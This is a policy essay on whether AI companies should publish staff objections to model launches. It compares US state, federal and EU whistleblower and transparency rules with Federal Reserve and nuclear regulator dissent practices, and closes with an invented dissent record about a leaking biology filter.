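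The New York State Senate's copy of the amended act lists no section on protecting employees. New Yorkers have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is in some ways more generous than SB 53. It covers former employees and many contractors, and protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger is legal and falls far short of a catastrophe. They can report to a manager or a public body, though they must usually try to tell the employer before going to the government. An employee in New York who thought a chatbot endangered teenagers would have a better claim than many in California. An evaluator who thought only that the tests were rushed would still have to identify a danger.

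Illinois went further on publication by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must explain each departure from the law. Protections for employees who report violations start on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

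An auditor may find a disagreement in the company's files, but the auditor's job is to check compliance, and a company that overrules two reviewers by the proper procedure has complied. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called its audit requirements "all liability and no standards". The trade group has a point, since competent evaluators of AI risk still disagree about method. However, it is easier to audit whether a company kept its promises than whether its model is safe.

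### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell the regulator more than American laws do, but much of that information stays with the regulator. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

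A Code of Practice from July 2025 details what the EU AI Act requires for the most powerful models, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by launch. In it, the company must justify accepting the remaining risk and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether input from outside evaluators informed the decision.

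This is the closest any current rule comes to requiring companies to report dissent. A regulator who read that "the committee considered the evidence and approved the launch" could ask whether anyone had voted against it. But the company doesn't have to volunteer the answer. The public sees at most a summary of the report, and signatories promise to publish one only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under the Code, signs of a healthy risk culture include staff being able to challenge decisions and feeling comfortable raising concerns.

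The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 separately protects people who speak up, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It applies to contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Unlike SB 53, it can protect someone who goes to the press. This applies, for example, if they reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit (usually three months), or if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public.

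The EU Whistleblower Directive protects a person only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, so disagreeing with the company's judgement isn't enough. Member states apply the Directive through their own laws, so an employee in Dublin has a much clearer legal position than a colleague in San Francisco. The AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the Directive covered breaches of the AI Act, so early users could report confidentially but weren't necessarily protected from retaliation.

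| Law | What the company must publish | Whom it protects | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and launch report | Safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, internally or to officials | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework and launch report | Nobody under the act itself; older labour law protects many workers | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, launch report and redacted yearly audit | Covered employees who report a violation | Employee protections January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
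| EU AI Act, Code and Directive | Limited summaries; fuller reports go to the AI Office | Current and former workers who report a breach, sometimes even to the press | Company duties August 2025; protection and enforcement August 2026 |

### What Congress has proposed

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would suit dissent over launches better than SB 53 does. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to be illegal or threaten 50 lives. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

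Broader bills have been inconsistent about protecting staff. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it would have protected employees and contractors, but only for reporting violations of federal law or regulations on AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) adds that, unlike California and Illinois, the draft didn't require companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

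The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

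When Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, it had stronger outside checks but apparently no whistleblower section. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Large developers would publish a framework and a redacted yearly audit.
- The very largest would hire a licensed evaluator with access to unredacted records at any time.
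- An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

The evaluator could greatly help the engineer, whose email about the filter would be among the records open to inspection. But the summary mentions no duty to interview staff or record their objections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. An evaluator might still find the email by searching, but the bill would give the engineer no new protection for pointing it out.

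Senate negotiators worked on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic spurred the talks. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited it with bringing together Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, partly because Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher still at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's warning within hours. General alarm can therefore move legislators even when it includes no information about a particular launch. The effect was limited, though, and by September 29 it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI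 safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Safety advocates wanted binding rules, but their priorities for the bill didn't include protecting staff. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, called for, at minimum, enforceable government standards, mandatory independent audits and room for states to go further. They listed whistleblower protections among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Making it easier to sue would probably bring more internal emails to light.

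Anthropic was circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

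In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. That suspicion is reasonable when a market leader proposes regulation, but it is a weak objection to inside evaluators, who would make it harder for Anthropic to keep a dispute to itself. An evaluator working in the office could hear an argument that nobody wrote down, though whether the public learned of it would depend on what the law let the evaluator publish.

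### Has Washington overridden the states?

Congress hasn't overridden the state laws on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and no later proposal to override them has become law.

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws selectively. According to Trahan's office, it targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. SB 53's employee protections aren't obviously on that list, so they might survive. But they partly depend on the state's transparency rules. If those rules were blocked, employees could no longer use SB 53 to report that the company had broken them, which is the best argument available to the evaluator with the rushed tests. They would have to show a catastrophic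 danger instead.

The Trump administration has also challenged state AI laws in court. In January, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memo set up a team to bring these challenges. The department then joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described this as apparently the department's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the president ordered such challenges. The Colorado law covers uses such as mortgage lending and hiring, not catastrophic risk, and the department doesn't appear to have sued over the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois.

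### Use so far

California doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 for what a company published, or failed to publish, about a launch. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by launching a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The group based its accusation on a comparison of the framework with what OpenAI had published about the launch, so a duty to publish can expose a possible violation without an insider's help. But the comparison couldn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had raised the same point before the launch.

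There is no public case of an AI employee winning a retaliation claim under SB 53, but confidential reports could have led to changes that outsiders never heard about. From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals for the employee reports it has reviewed. The totals might not identify any particular launch, but they should give outsiders the first official count of how often safety staff at AI companies report concerns to the state.

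## Would publishing dissent improve decisions or make people less candid?

No law requires AI companies to publish their employees' objections to a launch, but any company could choose to. The best reason not to is that employees may stop saying what they think if they expect outsiders to read it.

### The case against publication

Useful objections often begin as hunches. An engineer who suspects that a filter is leaking needs to be able to ask "this may be nothing, but could someone look?" even if most such hunches are wrong. If the question stays private, a wrong guess takes an hour of a colleague's time. If outsiders will read the question, a wrong guess could embarrass the engineer and cause a bad headline, so the engineer may wait for proof, which may not arrive until after the launch.

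Publishing dissent could make decisions worse. In an invented example, ten employees have doubts about a launch. If dissent stays private, eight of them speak up and managers act on 30% of what they hear, which fixes 2.4 problems on average (8 × 0.3). If dissent is published, managers pay more attention and act on 50%, but only four employees speak up, so the average falls to 2 (4 × 0.5). Outsiders would know more about the launch, but it would be less safe. Publication improves decisions only if it increases the share of concerns managers act on by a larger factor than it reduces the number of people who speak up.

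Published dissent would also help people who sue, because they could read about a leaking filter without waiting for discovery. Company lawyers would have even more reason to discourage written warnings, and executives might delay safe launches because overruling anybody would look bad in court. Some of this legal pressure is appropriate, since a company that ignores a sound warning should pay for the harm. Legislators could limit the problem by restricting the use of published dissent as evidence. In US damages suits over air accidents, for example, lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual findings.

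Details that could help attackers are a simpler matter, because the company can withhold them until it has fixed the weakness.

Publication could also produce too much dissent. A tester might object to every launch to have a record of warning about whatever goes wrong. An ambitious researcher might exaggerate a doubt to impress the public or a future employer. If every launch came with forty objections, executives and outsiders would soon ignore them all. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reviews economic models in which experts who are unsure of their ability go along with the group, while confident experts take contrary positions to look clever.

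### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, accidentally created a test of whether publication makes people less candid. Since the 1970s, staff had taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and had kept typed transcripts. Members believed that the tapes were erased, and most didn't learn about the transcripts until October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed that it would release future ones too. Researchers could therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew that outsiders would read it. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

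In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed a rate, the other members gave their views, and the voting members then voted. Meade and Stasavage used the transcripts to record whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan, regardless of how that member voted. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, when the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts, even accounting for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Members' votes, which the Fed had published all along, did not change.

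The votes are a useful but weak check. If members had simply agreed with Greenspan more after 1993, they should also have voted against him less often. But votes on this committee were nearly always unanimous or close to it, so they had little room to change.

Hansen and colleagues studied the same eight years with software that sorts words into topics. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, and analysed each meeting's discussions of the economy and of policy separately. Members prepare their views on the economy over several weeks, but in the policy discussion they have to respond to the chair's proposal and to one another. The table shows the results for the policy discussion. Its last column compares newcomers with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, because people with less of a reputation should care more about how they look.

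| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Statements made | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | No significant change | +3.5% |

The last row comes closest to measuring dissent. Hansen and colleagues used Meade's coding to identify the topics members discussed when they disagreed with Greenspan, then used each member's topics to estimate how likely that member was to be disagreeing. Relative to veterans, newcomers became about three percentage points less likely to dissent. The figures in the paper imply that the usual chance of dissent was about one in six, so this was a drop of nearly a fifth. If AI staff raised objections less often by the same proportion, the loss would be real but recoverable. Managers who used to act on 30% of objections would have to act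 on about 37% to make up for it.

Newcomers also came better prepared. In the discussion of the economy, their use of numbers rose by 48% relative to veterans, and they raised a wider range of topics. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, became more likely to take up the topics newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues therefore think the gain in preparation mattered at least as much as the loss from conformity. They may be right, but influence is an indirect sign of quality, and neither team showed whether the committee set better or worse interest rates after 1993.

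Meade and Stasavage found that the committee as a whole dissented less, while Hansen and colleagues found no significant change in the average and attributed the conformity to less experienced members. Hansen and colleagues also warn against simply comparing the years before and after 1993, because the economy had changed too. Their comparison of newcomers with veterans in the same meetings avoids that problem. The safest conclusion is that publicity made junior members more cautious in live debate.

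Some disagreement may also have moved outside the meetings, where Calomiris (2020) argues that the Fed's governors settle embarrassing disputes. The governors cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but only four came after 1993, while the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks cast 72. The governors work in the same buildings as the chair, and one former governor, Laurence Meyer, recalled that the chair used to visit each of them in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Something other than the transcripts may explain why the governors dissented so rarely, and Hansen and colleagues found that their own results grew stronger when they looked at the presidents alone. But if publication moves arguments into private conversations, the people making the decision can still hear them, while outsiders cannot.

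### How far a central bank resembles an AI company

The Fed and AI companies both have a small group of experts, a powerful leader and decisions that nobody can prove right in advance. But disagreeing is much safer at the Fed. A full term as governor lasts 14 years, and a governor who annoys the chair keeps the job. The engineer with the leaking biology filter could lose a job and valuable equity. Nobody can sue the Fed for setting the wrong interest rate, either. Publicity would therefore probably frighten AI staff more than the Fed's experience suggests.

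But the Fed published far more than an AI company would need to. It released nearly every word members spoke, under their own names, including half-finished thoughts. A company could keep its meetings and chats private and publish only the objections people still held when it decided whether to launch. These would be more like the members' votes, which publication didn't affect, or their prepared remarks, which it improved. The Fed studies are a good argument against publishing transcripts of launch meetings, but a much weaker one against publishing finished objections.

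### How the nuclear regulator handles disagreement

For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has asked its staff for written objections. An employee can file either a nonconcurrence against a document managers haven't yet signed or a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted.

In its directive on nonconcurrence, the NRC (2020) allowed the author of a document to object, along with anyone who contributed to it, reviewed it or had to approve it. Contractors could not. An employee who had failed to settle the matter informally went through these steps:

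1. The employee filled in a form with the reasons for the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative.
2. The employee's supervisor read it and, if the employee wanted a written answer, added comments.
3. A coordinator agreed a summary of the issues with the employee, then wrote an evaluation detailed enough for an independent reader to follow.
4. A senior manager, normally one level above the person who would sign the document, approved the answer.
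5. The signer issued the document. Except in rare cases, this had to wait until the evaluation was complete.

The employee could still disagree at the end, and the form recorded this. The form had to accompany any document that went up to the agency's top manager or the commissioners. In a paper on reactor oversight, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered "an alternative view expressed through a non-concurrence". Requiring the form to be attached addresses the problem of the team leader who turns "4 failures in 50" into "the filter stops 92%", because readers receive the original wording along with the summary.

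The NRC (2023) also opened the filing of differing professional opinions to contractors. A panel of staff who know the subject reviews the case, a senior official decides it, and the employee can appeal. Someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file the opinion for them.

Publication is much less certain at the NRC than at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the 2020 directive, an employee could ask for the form to be released, but managers decided whether to release it. If they did not, the form normally stayed on an internal system that other NRC staff could read, although outsiders could request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

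Staff rarely use either procedure. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten or fewer cases a year, out of thousands of decisions. The right to object in writing has therefore not produced large amounts of self-protective paperwork. But the number might be low because staff are afraid to object, and there is some evidence for this.

The evidence comes from a redacted internal study released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In a 2015 survey, about 62% of staff were willing to use the agency's dissent procedures and about 15% were not. Of the unwilling, 82% feared negative consequences, or roughly one in eight of all staff (0.15 × 0.82 ≈ 0.12). About a third of all staff thought that filing harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know whether it did.

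People who had filed dissents gave a bleaker account. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of those who answered a survey reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Very few people had filed, however, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

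It is harder to establish whether managers punished dissenters. The agency's inspector general confirmed that several people received lower ratings right after filing, but couldn't show that the filing was the reason, and each year some people's ratings fall anyway. The NRC concluded that the data did not prove widespread reprisal. David Lochbaum, who had requested the study, took the opposite view in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Either way, the fear of punishment is enough to keep some people quiet.

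The NRC blacked out the survey percentages in the study because so few people had filed objections, and the forms it had released might already have made some of their names public. On a small AI safety team, leaving a name off an objection may likewise do little to hide who wrote it.

The NRC was also slow to resolve dissent. A nonconcurrence used to take 59 business days. In March 2026, under pressure from Congress and the president, the agency set a target of 11 to 15, and two trial cases averaged 7.5. It also cut its target for differing opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety and spend more effort on the serious ones. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had recommended "off-ramps" that would settle differing opinions without escalation. Faster answers help, but the ranking gives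 great power to whoever decides that an objection is minor. Even 7.5 business days would be too slow for an engineer with four days until launch, unless the launch had to wait for an answer.

### Five designs for AI launches

An AI company can vary who sees an objection, when they see it and whose name is on it, which gives it options between total secrecy and publishing transcripts as the Fed does.

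| Design | Who sees the dissent, and when | Under whose name | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent statement in the system card | Everyone, at launch | The company's | A card that gives only one view | The company can soften the objection |
| Signed review by an internal team | Everyone, at launch | The team's | Softening by managers | Objections from outside the team |
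| Confidential filing with a regulator | Officials, before or after launch | The employee's, known to officials | Fear of publicity | The public learns nothing |
| Access for outside evaluators | The evaluator, before launch; the public, through its report | The evaluator's | Objections that nobody wrote down | The company may control access and publication |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, after a fix or a fixed date | Any of these | Help to attackers | Customers at launch |

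A dissent statement would work best if the company had to report the number of dissents at every launch, even when there were none. A signed report of zero would let outsiders tell an undisputed launch from a disputed one, provided the company faced a penalty for a false report. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might provide that penalty for some launches.

A team's signed review is harder for managers to weaken, particularly if the company adopts the FDA's rule that nobody may alter a finished review. Anthropic published such a review in 2025, though five months after the launch. Signing as a team also spreads the risk of retaliation, since it is easier to retaliate against one engineer than against a whole team. But a team that must agree on a text may drop the objection of its most worried member. A sensible rule would let any member add a paragraph of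 their own.

Confidential filing protects the employee best but informs the public least. It also depends on officials who can understand the objection and act before the launch. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviewed the channels through which US government employees can register dissent. It recommended more transparency about how employees use them and more oversight by Congress. Yearly totals of employee reports would provide a modest form of that transparency for AI, and California will start publishing some in 2027.

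Employees may tell an outside evaluator about objections they would never put in writing. But evaluators usually need the company's permission to be there and want to keep their access, so they may be reluctant to publish what they hear. A contract that lets them publish the number of unresolved objections without further approval would help.

Delaying publication solves the security problem, but the length of the delay matters a great deal. A five-year delay, like the Fed's for its meeting transcripts, would outlast most AI models several times over. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar limit would suit a weak safeguard. Without a deadline, a company could promise to publish after fixing the problem and never do so.

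The most promising arrangement combines three of these. On launch day, the company would publish a brief statement and give an outside evaluator the full record. It would publish that record once it had fixed the problem or after 90 days, whichever came first. Junior staff would face less publicity than the Fed's newcomers, and customers would know from the start that someone had wanted to delay the launch.

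### What a record could look like

Here is such a record for the leaking biology filter, with invented details. Its layout loosely follows the form that goes with the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page*.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Launch | Model K, general release, March 12 |
| Objectors | Two of the nine members of the biology safeguards team, March 8 |
| Claim | The company should delay the release by a week, because the March 5 update made the biology filter leak. |
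| Evidence | The updated filter let through 4 of 50 dangerous test requests. The previous version let through none of the same 50. All four requests used [redacted]. |
| Answer | Head of safety, March 10: a second filter, which checks the model's answers, stopped three of the four. Chance could explain the difference between the versions. The previous filter blocks many harmless medical questions. |
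| Reply | The objectors still disagree. They want a larger test before the release, not after it. |
| Decision | Chief executive, March 11: release on March 12. Test the filter on 500 requests by March 19 and restore the previous version if more than 5 get through. |
| Outcome | 31 of the 500 got through. The company restored the previous version on March 20. |
| Redactions | The feature that the four requests shared, and how the second filter works. An outside evaluator has read both and agrees that they could help an attacker. |

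Once the company publishes this on March 20, it passes all four tests of legibility:

- **Which decision:** the general release of Model K on March 12.
- **What the objectors wanted:** a week's delay.
- **Why:** the filter had started to leak. The redactions hide how to get past it, but a reader can still see how often it failed and judge whether that justified a delay.
- **How the company resolved it:** the chief executive overruled the objectors, on a condition that later led the company to reverse the update.

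The company couldn't safely publish that much on launch day because the filter was still leaking. It could have written: "Two employees asked for a week's delay because of a safeguard. The chief executive declined and ordered a further test by March 19. We will publish the full record by June 10." This statement passes every test except the third, and a hospital that had planned to start using Model K that morning could decide to wait for the result of the further test.

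The record would put more pressure on the people who answered the objection than on those who made it. The head of safety admitted that one reason to keep the new filter was that the old one annoyed customers, and might have left this out if outsiders were going to read it. Publication can therefore make both sides less candid. The evaluator could check for this by comparing the written answer with what people said in the meeting.

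In this example the objectors were right, but if only 2 of the 500 requests had got through, the same record would have supported the chief executive. A company that published a record for every disputed launch would eventually have some that supported each side. Outsiders would have good reason to trust the executives who overruled the objectors if follow-up tests supported the objectors in only one case out of ten, but the company's own board would probably want to know if the figure were seven out of ten.
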